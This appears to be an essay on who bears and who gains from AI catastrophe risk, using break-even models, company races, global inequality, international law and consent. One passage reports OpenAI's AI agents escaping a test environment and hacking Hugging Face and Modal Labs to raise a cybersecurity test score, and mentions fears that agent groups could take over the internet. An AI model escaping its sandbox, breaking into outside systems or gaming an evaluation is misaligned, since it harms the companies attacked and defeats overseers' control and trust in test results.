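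Extra votes for parents could offset some of this if they used them for their children's benefit. But the polls suggest that the electorate's age matters less than this calculation implies. In Pew's February survey, a majority of every adult age group said AI was moving too fast, so giving one group more votes wouldn't have changed the result.

Age may matter more when a few leaders decide. An 80-year-old leader who followed the simple rule and thought only of his own survival would launch at a risk of 38%, while a 30-year-old would wait until it had fallen to about 5%. Most leaders care about other people too, but those with few years left may still find arguments for speed more persuasive.

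The opposite problem could arise if the people in charge are always young. Bostrom notes that each new group that benefits from waiting may have its own reasons to delay. Suppose a new group of 30-year-olds takes over every year. The first group plans to launch after 22 years, when its members will be 52 and the risk will be about 5%. But the people in charge by then will be 30 and will want to wait for a lower risk. The launch will happen only after 39 years, when the risk has fallen to 1%. Bostrom expects competition between developers would usually prevent endless delay, but a single dominant company or an international body could keep postponing the launch.

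## Those who profit from speed and those who only bear the risk

Two people of the same age may also want different launch dates because one of them owns part of an AI company. Suppose a founder and a worker each consume $40,000 a year and have a v of 6. Successful AI would raise the founder's consumption a hundredfold and the worker's by 10%. With log utility, the founder breaks even at a 43% risk of extinction and the worker at 1.6%. With γ = 2, their break-even risks are 14% and 1.5%.

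Few founders of large AI companies live on $40,000 a year, and richer people have more to lose. In the table, the gain is still hundredfold, but the founder's current consumption varies. All these figures are illustrations based on Jones's utility function.

| Founder's consumption today | v with γ = 1 | Limit with γ = 1 | v with γ = 2 | Limit with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6 | 43% | 6 | 14% |
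| $400,000 | 8.3 | 36% | 69 | 1.4% |
| $4 million | 10.6 | 30% | 699 | 0.14% |

With γ = 2, a founder who already consumes $400,000 a year would accept slightly less risk than the worker. Money can explain why such a founder would take a large risk only if γ is close to 1, and most economists think it is higher. An employee who isn't rich yet may have a stronger financial motive than the founder. With γ = 2, an engineer who consumes $80,000 a year and expects her shares to raise this tenfold would accept a risk of 6.5%.

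### Why the gap may be wider than money suggests

Concentrated ownership of AI can increase the catastrophe risk that owners would accept and reduce the risk that everyone else would. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how a few companies could control much of the world's cognitive labour, because advanced AI needs huge investments and secret knowledge, and a company can sell the same system everywhere. Owners who no longer needed workers would have little reason to support public education or a basic income. If AI reduced the worker's consumption by 10%, the worker's break-even risk would be zero, because even a perfectly safe AI would leave the worker worse off.

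Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. How concentrated the economy becomes depends on whether the leading companies can stay ahead, since cheap competitors would pass more of the gains on to customers. But he thinks the bond between owners and workers could break even without such concentration.

Someone who is already rich may care more about status than money. Suppose the founder who consumes $400,000 would find life 10% better as the person who built the first superintelligence. With γ = 2, that would raise the founder's limit from 1.4% to 10.4%. Nobody has measured this motive, so the 10% is a guess. Some leaders also have personal reasons to want faster medical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

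Rivalry can make cautious founders take risks that none of them would choose for the world. Suppose four companies each add an independent 1% risk of extinction. Each founder consumes $400,000, has a risk aversion (γ) of 2 and expects a hundredfold gain from staying in the race. A founder who quits keeps their current consumption but still faces the risk from the other three companies.

| What happens | One founder's expected utility |
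|---|---|
| Nobody builds the AI | 6.90 |
| All four build it | 6.72 |
| This founder quits and the other three build it | 6.70 |

All four would prefer a joint halt, but none would gain by quitting alone. Together they run a risk of 3.9%, nearly three times the 1.4% that each would accept.

A founder may also believe that staying in the race makes everyone safer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says a careful company can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies often become more interested in those practices. If Anthropic does reduce the total risk, even someone who would accept no extinction risk should want it to continue. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also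 speeds up the field. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and its owners have a strong financial reason to believe that it reduces the total risk.

The threat of lawsuits usually gives companies a reason to care about harm to strangers, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. At $10 million per life, that would cover about 150,000 deaths. Further deaths would cost the shareholders nothing, because they can't lose more than their shares. Liability therefore gives a company a reason to prevent an accident that kills thousands, but little extra reason to prevent one that kills millions. If everyone died, nobody could sue, and the damages at the same rate would be more than 50,000 times what the company was worth.

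### Why AI shares don't fully protect households

People who expect to lose income because of AI could buy shares in AI companies, so that they profit if AI takes their jobs. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, explores this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen wrote the preface, but AI agents produced the model and most of the text, so the results deserve extra scrutiny.

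The model has two groups. A typical household works and buys publicly traded shares, while AI owners hold private stakes that the household can't buy. Each year, there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. It has one of two results:

- **Extinction.** Consumption falls to zero for everyone, and all shares become worthless.
- **No extinction.** In the main example, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. If the household started with 70% of all consumption, the owners' consumption would more than triple.

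The household wants public AI shares because they pay well just when it loses income. In the example, AI companies go from paying 15% of all dividends to 32%, and their total dividends more than triple. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, while other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. Chen's main result is that part of the high price of AI shares may be a payment for insurance against that loss of income.

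This insurance is incomplete because much of the gain goes to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet. The model also fixes the household's loss in advance, so the household's demand for AI shares raises their price without reducing that loss. The model can help explain share prices, but we can't use it to estimate how much protection a real household would get.

Shares provide no protection against extinction. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would cost 20.5 times their dividends instead of 26.5, because nobody would collect a payout in those cases. That is still a far higher multiple than for other shares, so high AI share prices don't prove that investors consider extinction unlikely.

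Chen's model also suggests that people who can't buy enough protection may want to block AI even when it would increase total consumption. In a second example, the household has a γ of 10 and its share is more than twice as likely to rise as to fall, yet it would still permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI. If it could buy private AI shares, it would get the 50% growth in either case and would no longer want to stop AI.

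Chen warns in the preface that the general version of this result is wrong as written, because it should have excluded extinction. The utility formula assigns a negative utility to every living person and zero to extinction, so the household treats extinction as an improvement. Without extinction, the result holds, but it requires a lot of risk aversion. In Chen's second example, even if blocking AI were free, the household would block it only if its risk aversion, γ, were above about 5.

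Jones's utility function avoids this problem because it makes being alive better than being dead. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the same household would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.4% without private shares and 5.3% with them. If its share of consumption could only fall, the household would refuse even a perfectly safe AI if it had no private shares, but would still accept a risk of up to 5.3% if it had them. Taxing the owners and paying the household could have a similar effect.

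Some AI companies are going public. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares. That is only about 5% of the company's value at the time, and a worker without savings can't buy any shares.

### Why an employee may ignore a small contribution to the risk

Most people who work at AI companies don't decide whether to launch anything. One argument compares them to voters. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters gain little from studying policies and may as well believe whatever feels good. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". Similarly, an engineer who raises the risk of extinction by 0.001% is certain to receive a good salary, and may round the extra risk down to zero.

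Staying in the job makes sense for an engineer who is completely selfish. If the engineer's life is valued at $10 million, a 0.001% risk of death is equivalent to losing about $100, and no well-paid person would give up a career to avoid that. The company could also hire a replacement, so quitting might reduce the risk by even less.

But the conclusion changes if the engineer cares even slightly about other people. A 0.001% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. If she cares about each stranger one-millionth as much as about herself, the cost of her contribution rises from $100 to about $800,000. And if 10,000 employees each add an independent 0.001%, the total risk is about 9.5%. None of them can excuse their contribution because it is small, since the whole risk is made up of such contributions.

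The argument also doesn't excuse the few people whose decisions matter a lot. A chief scientist who refuses to start a dangerous training run might delay it by months, which would change the risk far more than an ordinary engineer's resignation.

In July 2026, many employees said publicly that AI is dangerous, even though the comparison with voters also suggests that they will avoid believing this, since the belief would make their work unpleasant and help nobody.

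### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

At one count, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

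The statement's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone who thinks the present risk is acceptable could therefore sign it. News reports, including Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, often described it as a call to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes large differences among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

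The statement is still good evidence that many employees don't simply ignore the danger. Signing was possibly risky, at least for people who worried about their employer's reaction. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from July 28, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it can make a person feel better in the same way voting can. We also can't tell from the statement how employees who chose not to sign feel about the risk.

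OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's Sam Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

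In September, Amodei went further, calling for slower progress and committing Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and then governments around the world to do the same. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

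Jensen Huang disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. UA.News points out that his company, Nvidia, sells the chips AI developers use, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next flagship model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects would continue, according to UA.News, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company's safeguards weren't good enough by January. He also proposed a law limiting how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

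### Risk estimates, risk tolerance or commercial interest

A leader might call for a slowdown because they now think the risk is higher or because they are now willing to accept less of it, and the public statement could be identical in both cases.

Amodei's stated reasons are mainly about the size of the danger. He wrote in September that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months, a group of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet. Altman likewise called for more caution after the incident. Both men had changed their estimates of the risk, and neither said he had become less willing to accept a given risk.

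Amodei also changed his mind about what a delay would achieve. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling more powerful ones. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk a lot. This is a reason to wait even if the present risk and a person's tolerance stay the same. As in Bostrom's timing model, faster safety progress can justify a longer wait.

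Commercial interest could produce the same public statements. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that investors may not like spending billions on a race to build ever more capable models. Each new generation costs more, so a slower race could give AI companies an easier route to profit. In early June, Anthropic filed a draft for its share listing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and it listed its shares in November. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the September essay as marketing for the listing.

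If the essay had been only that, Amodei would have had little reason to announce a delay 11 days after the listing. But the delay didn't obviously cost shareholders money. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The company also joined an MSCI share index that day and received a favourable broker rating, so we can't tell how investors would have reacted to the delay alone.

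A slowdown that applies to every company may also protect the leaders from competition. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, because companies usually win such favours slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Amodei wants his proposed rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare smaller rivals, but he leaves the cutoff to regulators.

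ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This fits the example of the four founders, who all keep building while preferring a joint halt, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders are hypocritical or have a high tolerance for risk. Companies may also find it hard to agree on a halt among themselves, since competition law could treat their agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

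Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage, so his support for it doesn't show how much profit he would give up for lower risk. Giving up a large profit while rivals continue would be stronger evidence of low risk tolerance. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the six-week delay may be another example.

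OpenAI made the clearest statement about tolerance, saying it would rather give up superintelligence than build it if that meant losing human control. This rules out building it when humans would certainly lose control, but leaves open whether OpenAI would accept a 1% or a 10% chance of that. Its proposed limit on superintelligence doesn't settle this either. OpenAI wants to measure a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text, and Pachocki admits that companies calculate this differently. Amodei would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what probability of catastrophe he would consider unsafe.

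## Countries that bear the risk and gain little

Most of the companies building the most advanced AI are American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese. People in the other 191 UN member states own few shares in these companies and can't vote for the governments that regulate them, but would also die in an AI catastrophe.

Suppose a bloc of countries with 0.4 billion people is building an AI. If it succeeds, consumption will rise by 50% inside the bloc and by 2% for the other 7.6 billion people. Everyone has log utility and a v of 6. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

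The bloc's break-even risk is log 1.5 / (6 + log 1.5), or 6.3%. For everyone else, it is log 1.02 / (6 + log 1.02), or 0.33%. A planner who adds up all 8 billion utilities starts from a total of 48 and gains 0.4 × 0.405 + 7.6 × 0.0198, or 0.313, if the AI succeeds. The planner's limit is therefore 0.313/48.313, or 0.65%. The bloc has 5% of the people but gets just over half the total gain in utility.

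| Actual risk | People in the bloc | Everyone else | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33% | Gain | Gain | Rises |
| 0.33% to 0.65% | Gain | Lose | Rises |
| 0.65% to 6.3% | Gain | Lose | Falls |
| Above 6.3% | Lose | Lose | Falls |

A bloc that considers only its own people will go ahead at any risk below 6.3%, but everyone else expects to lose if the risk is above 0.33%. At a risk of 3%, the gamble is as good for people in the bloc as a guaranteed 24% rise in consumption, and as bad for everyone else as a permanent 15% cut. Because there are 19 times as many people outside the bloc as in it, their total loss is about 14 times the bloc's gain.

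Both a worldwide majority vote and Weitzman's three-quarters rule would set the cap at 0.33%, since 95% of people live outside the bloc. But the bloc would have little reason to accept the result. The conflict would disappear if everyone gained 50%, so we need to know how unequal the gains from AI are likely to be.

### Who gains from AI today

The most detailed estimates come from *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Fan and Nguyen used five samples, each of about a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the latest from February 2026. Anthropic had matched the conversations to work tasks, and Claude had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen valued the time saved at local wages, then scaled the result up to cover other AI services.

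By one estimate, AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, and high-income countries get 96% of this. Some of the imbalance reflects higher wages, since an hour saved in Germany is worth more dollars than an hour saved in Uganda. For break-even risk, gains as a share of income are more informative, because with log utility an extra 1% of consumption adds the same utility at any income. These shares are also very unequal, at 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries. If people's consumption rose by these percentages and everyone had a v of 6, their break-even risks would be about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.02%.

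The gains are also uneven within poor countries. In Tanzania, almost all the gains go to professional occupations, which employ fewer than 5% of workers. A Tanzanian farmer may therefore gain nothing from AI even if the country as a whole gains a little. However, AI use is spreading to lower-paid occupations in many countries. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the gains became less concentrated in 53 of the 110 countries that Fan and Nguyen could compare.

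These estimates are rough. They rely on one company's users and leave out China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. The total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion, depending on the assumed size of the market. Time saved also doesn't automatically become extra output or higher pay. But the gap between rich and poor countries is so large that measurement error alone probably doesn't explain it.

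### Who may gain over the next decade

Today's pattern may not last, because poorer countries often adopt new technologies later. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled the next ten years in another IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI*. They assumed that AI raises productivity more in countries where more jobs are suited to it and where governments, workers and digital infrastructure are better prepared. In their main scenarios, they also assumed that every country has full access to the technology.

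The table shows their more optimistic estimates of output growth. The last column is illustrative and assumes that consumption rises permanently by the same percentage and that everyone has log utility and a v of 6.

| Region | Extra output after ten years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 0.87% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 0.76% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 0.71% |
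| China | 3.5% | 0.57% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 0.52% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 0.49% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.44% |

Cerutti and colleagues estimate that the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, whereas one group in the two-bloc example gained 25 times as much as the other. If the estimates are right, countries should disagree much less about the acceptable risk than that example suggests.

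But their model describes AI that gradually makes existing work more productive, and an AI powerful enough to threaten extinction might change the economy far more. Very large gains for everyone wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict. If consumption rose tenfold in the countries that built such an AI and doubled everywhere else, the limits would be 28% and 10% respectively, and the other countries would expect to lose from any gamble with a risk between those levels.

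Some countries might also become poorer. Cerutti and colleagues cite a model by Alonso and colleagues in which robots replace unskilled workers and developing countries' GDP may fall. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Many countries have grown richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour. If robots made labour costs less important, factories could move back to rich countries, and investors might follow. About 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff who discussed such scenarios at a workshop in December 2025 expected emerging and low-income countries to gain on the whole, but less than advanced economies. A country whose people became poorer would have a break-even risk of zero unless AI also brought them other benefits, such as better medicine.

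Gains that arrive late also justify less risk. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) model economies in which better-prepared countries adopt AI early. Poorer countries adopt it later and at first grow more slowly because borrowing becomes more expensive. Suppose a country's consumption is 2% lower for ten years and 10% higher after that. If people discount the future by 2% a year, to allow for both impatience and the chance of dying, this would justify a risk of at most about 1.2%. An immediate 10% gain would justify a risk of up to 1.6%.

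Other research broadly agrees about who will gain most. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) notes that AI mainly helps knowledge-intensive services, which are a small part of poor countries' economies. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* also finds larger short-run gains in countries with more skilled workers and better digital infrastructure. But the Bank for International Settlements' *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) stresses how much emerging economies differ. India's software industry may do well while a copper exporter sees little change, so "other countries" are not a single group with a single limit on acceptable risk.

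### Computing capacity and control

AI companies and computers are even more concentrated than AI use. According to UN Geneva (2025), 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of the world's private investment in research and development. eTrade for all quotes Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union as saying that Africa's share of the world's data capacity is below 1%, and that closing the infrastructure gap by 2030 would take $2.6 trillion of investment.

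A country can benefit from AI without having its own data centres. A Kenyan accountant, for example, can use a model running in Virginia. But most of the profit will go abroad. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI depends heavily on insecure data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer ones capture the value.

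Relying on foreign computers also means that another government can cut off access. In one scenario from Cerutti and colleagues, export restrictions and shortages of advanced chips halve AI's productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. AI's effect on growth is then more than three times as large in the United States as in low-income countries. People in a country that might lose access have less reason to accept a risk now in return for benefits later, especially if the government that controls access is also asking them to take the risk.

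Foreign data centres are one obstacle among several. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists computing power, affordable internet connections, useful local data and digital skills as conditions for benefiting fully from AI. For example, a farmer without a reliable internet connection will get little from a free chatbot.

### The case for speed on behalf of the poor

Jones's point that poorer people may be more willing to gamble also applies across countries. With log utility, someone who consumes $4,000 a year has a v of 3.7 instead of 6, which raises their risk limit for the 2.7% gain in the table from 0.44% to 0.72%, close to the American limit of 0.87%. If AI gave everyone an extra $1,000 a year, that person would accept a 5.7% risk, compared with 0.4% for someone who consumes $40,000.

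Poor people also have fewer years left on average, which strengthens Bostrom's case for an earlier launch. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Bostrom explains that the gap in average years left is considerably smaller, because poor countries have much younger populations, but it doesn't close.

Suppose the average person has 35 years left to live in a poor country and 45 in a rich one, and AI would give everyone 20 more. Ignoring discounting and changes in income, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 36% in the poor country and 31% in the rich one. A planner who gives priority to the worse off would have another reason to move quickly.

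This argument depends on the benefits reaching poor people, and Bostrom deliberately leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country will gain more than everyone else. If new treatments reached the poor country so late that they added only five years of life, its limit would fall from 36% to 12.5%. Such delays have happened before. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still weren't getting them.

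Giving priority to the worse off can even be a reason for caution. Suppose the planner in the two-bloc example counts everyone outside the bloc twice because most of them are poorer, and all other numbers stay the same. The planner's limit falls from 0.65% to 0.49% because the small gains of people outside the bloc now count for more. The same weighting would raise the limit if people outside the bloc gained the most. Sharing the gains could therefore make speed more attractive to poorer countries, but how richer countries would pay them remains an open question.

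### What people in different countries think of AI

People in several emerging economies are more optimistic about AI than people in rich countries. In a 2024 Ipsos poll across 32 countries, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

National income doesn't fully explain why concern about AI differs between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 19% of Indians. But 48% of Brazilians were also more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% of South Koreans, although South Korea is much richer than Brazil.

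These results are a problem for anyone who claims to oppose fast AI development on behalf of the world's poor. Many people in emerging economies apparently expect to share in the benefits, and they may be right. They know their own needs better than a foreign economist does, and a cheap AI tutor or medical adviser could be worth more where teachers and doctors are scarce.

Still, the questions were about everyday AI, and someone can like a translation app without accepting a 1% risk of extinction. Ipsos's online samples also overrepresent educated city-dwellers in many emerging economies, the group that Fan and Nguyen find is getting most of the gains. Many others know little about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans. We can't infer what Indians or Kenyans would accept from the Australian survey that did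 ask about a 1% risk of catastrophe.

### What international law offers

A country can do many things on its own territory that endanger its neighbours, but international law sets some limits. The best-known case concerned a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941, the tribunal held that a country may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal ordered controls on the smelter's emissions but let it keep operating.

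The Trail Smelter award dealt with damage that people could see and measure. AI catastrophe risk requires rules that apply before any damage occurs. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, drafted such rules in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in other countries, and their definition of risk includes a low probability of disaster, so a 1% chance of extinction would easily qualify.

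It is less clear whether the articles cover AI at all. They apply to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and the drafters had factories, dams and nuclear plants in mind. The articles would probably cover an AI that released a virus from a laboratory, but an AI that attacked foreign computers over the internet would be a harder case, even if people died as a result.

If the articles did apply, three of their duties would be especially useful to countries outside the bloc.

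| Duty | What it could mean for AI | Why it isn't a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Diligence | The government must assess the danger before authorising a system and take all appropriate measures to prevent or minimise it | The government can authorise a system that remains dangerous after it has taken those measures |
| Notice | The government must share its risk assessment and wait up to six months for other countries to reply | It can decide after that, and it can withhold information vital to national security or trade secrets |
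| Consultation | The government must negotiate in good faith and weigh its own benefits against the possible harm to others | If the talks fail, it can proceed as long as it takes the other countries' interests into account |

At the 10% yearly rate of safety progress used in the earlier examples, a six-month delay would only reduce a 3% risk to about 2.85%. The information might matter more than the delay, because other governments could have their own experts check the assessment. But the exception for secrets could cover much of what they would want to see.

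Courts and tribunals have refused to turn these duties into a veto. In the 1957 Lake Lanoux case, Spain objected to a French plan to divert water that flowed into Spain. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and consider its interests, but didn't need its consent. In 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina properly before authorising pulp mills on a shared river. The Court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy and let the remaining mill keep running.

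This reluctance has a sensible reason, since if every affected country had a veto, one government could block a useful dam or power station out of caution or spite. AI affects every country, so a veto would amount to the unanimity rule, and the most reluctant of 193 governments would set the limit for everyone. But the usual compromise, letting the activity continue and compensating the victims, can't work for extinction.

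The International Court of Justice strengthened the duty of diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges said unanimously that countries must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. A country that fails to do so may have to stop the wrongful conduct and pay for the damage. Because the duty is owed to all countries, even those that haven't yet suffered damage can demand that others comply.

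Small countries would benefit if the same reasoning applied to AI. They wouldn't need to prove that an AI company had already hurt their citizens, and a government couldn't escape responsibility just because a private company had built the system. The source of the danger would also be easier to identify, because a few companies build the most powerful AI, whereas almost everyone emits greenhouse gases. But the opinion is about the climate and the environment, so extending it to AI would require a new legal argument.

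It would also be hard to enforce. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so another country usually couldn't sue them there without their agreement. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The opinion wouldn't be binding or give countries outside the bloc the power to stop a launch, but it would give them a legal argument to use in negotiations.

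### Who has a voice now

Many countries have little influence even over discussions of AI. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, says that 118 countries are not represented in AI governance and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The figure of 118 predates August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created two institutions open to the whole world.

One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. They summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks but don't recommend policies. Their summaries could help countries that can't afford their own AI safety institutes and would otherwise have to rely on estimates from AI companies or the US and Chinese governments. The panel can't decide what risk is acceptable, though, and better evidence won't settle a dispute between countries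 that expect different gains.

The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every UN member can take part. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A delegate from Tanzania can object at these meetings to the risks American companies are taking, but the companies can ignore the objection.

The UN Security Council can impose binding obligations when it finds a threat to international peace, and Altman and Amodei briefed it on the dangers of AI in September 2026. But only 15 countries sit on the Council at a time, and five of them have a veto. Two of those five are the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so either could veto a resolution to restrain those companies, and the countries that only bear the risk have no power to stop a launch.

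Talks between the United States and China may be the most likely to affect the risk. After a summit that same month, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and Washington also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. If each country is rushing mainly because it fears the other, an agreement to slow down could make everyone safer, including people in countries that weren't consulted.

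But American and Chinese negotiators have no obligation to stop at a risk that other countries would accept. In the two-bloc example, an agreement that cut the risk from 6% to 3% would be a great improvement for everyone, but 3% is still about nine times what people outside the bloc would accept. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population.

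## Consent to a risk nobody can opt out of

Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have no say over the launch that causes it. Even someone who expected to gain from the gamble might object to that. We can set out the objection as a short argument:

1. Imposing a serious risk of death on people without their consent wrongs them.
2. The companies building the most advanced AI impose such a risk on everyone.
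3. Almost nobody has consented to it.
4. These companies therefore wrong almost everyone.

The argument from consent applies whether or not people expect to be better off. A doctor who operates on a sleeping patient without asking has wronged the patient, even if the operation was worth the risk and succeeded. If the argument works, a company could wrong people by exposing them to a risk without their consent, even if that risk is below their own break-even risk.

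### Häggström's taxi

Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't yet done when Häggström was writing. He concludes that three differences each give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, while the passengers know the risk they face. Far more is at stake with AI, both good and bad. And the driver asks permission, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the other 8 billion people.

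The second difference doesn't clearly support him. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, saving five minutes justifies a risk of only about 1 in 4 million, so the driver's 1% is about 42,000 times too high. AI, by contrast, might offer people years of life. A passenger having a heart attack might sensibly accept a 1% risk to reach the hospital sooner, but the driver would still have to ask the healthy passengers, who could get out first.

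### Do AI companies impose a serious risk?

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely may reject the second premise. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a reason why that belief may not be enough. He imagines checking a revolver and saying he knows it isn't loaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could still reasonably refuse, because higher stakes justify more doubt. Experts also make mistakes, and Hansson notes that for everyone else, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk.

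A developer's confidence in its own system therefore doesn't oblige other people to share that confidence. Häggström places the burden of proof on the developers and thinks they have failed to show that the risk is small.

A company may also say that its rivals would build the same system anyway. Häggström accepts that this helps explain the companies' behaviour but denies that it excuses them. If two gunmen fire at the same victim, neither can use the other's shot as a defence. A company would have a better defence if its participation made everyone safer, as Amodei claims Anthropic's does.

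### If every small risk needed consent

The first premise is harder to defend than it looks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation itself. If my right not to be killed covers every increase in my risk of death, I could stop you from driving in my town. Hansson adds that I could also stop you from heating your house with coal, because the smoke slightly endangers my health. If everyone could block everyone else, we would have "a society of stalemates".

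An obvious solution is to ignore risks below some limit, such as one in a million. Nozick objected that the traditional view of rights has no such limit for harms, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson agrees that a theory of rights gives no basis for choosing the limit.

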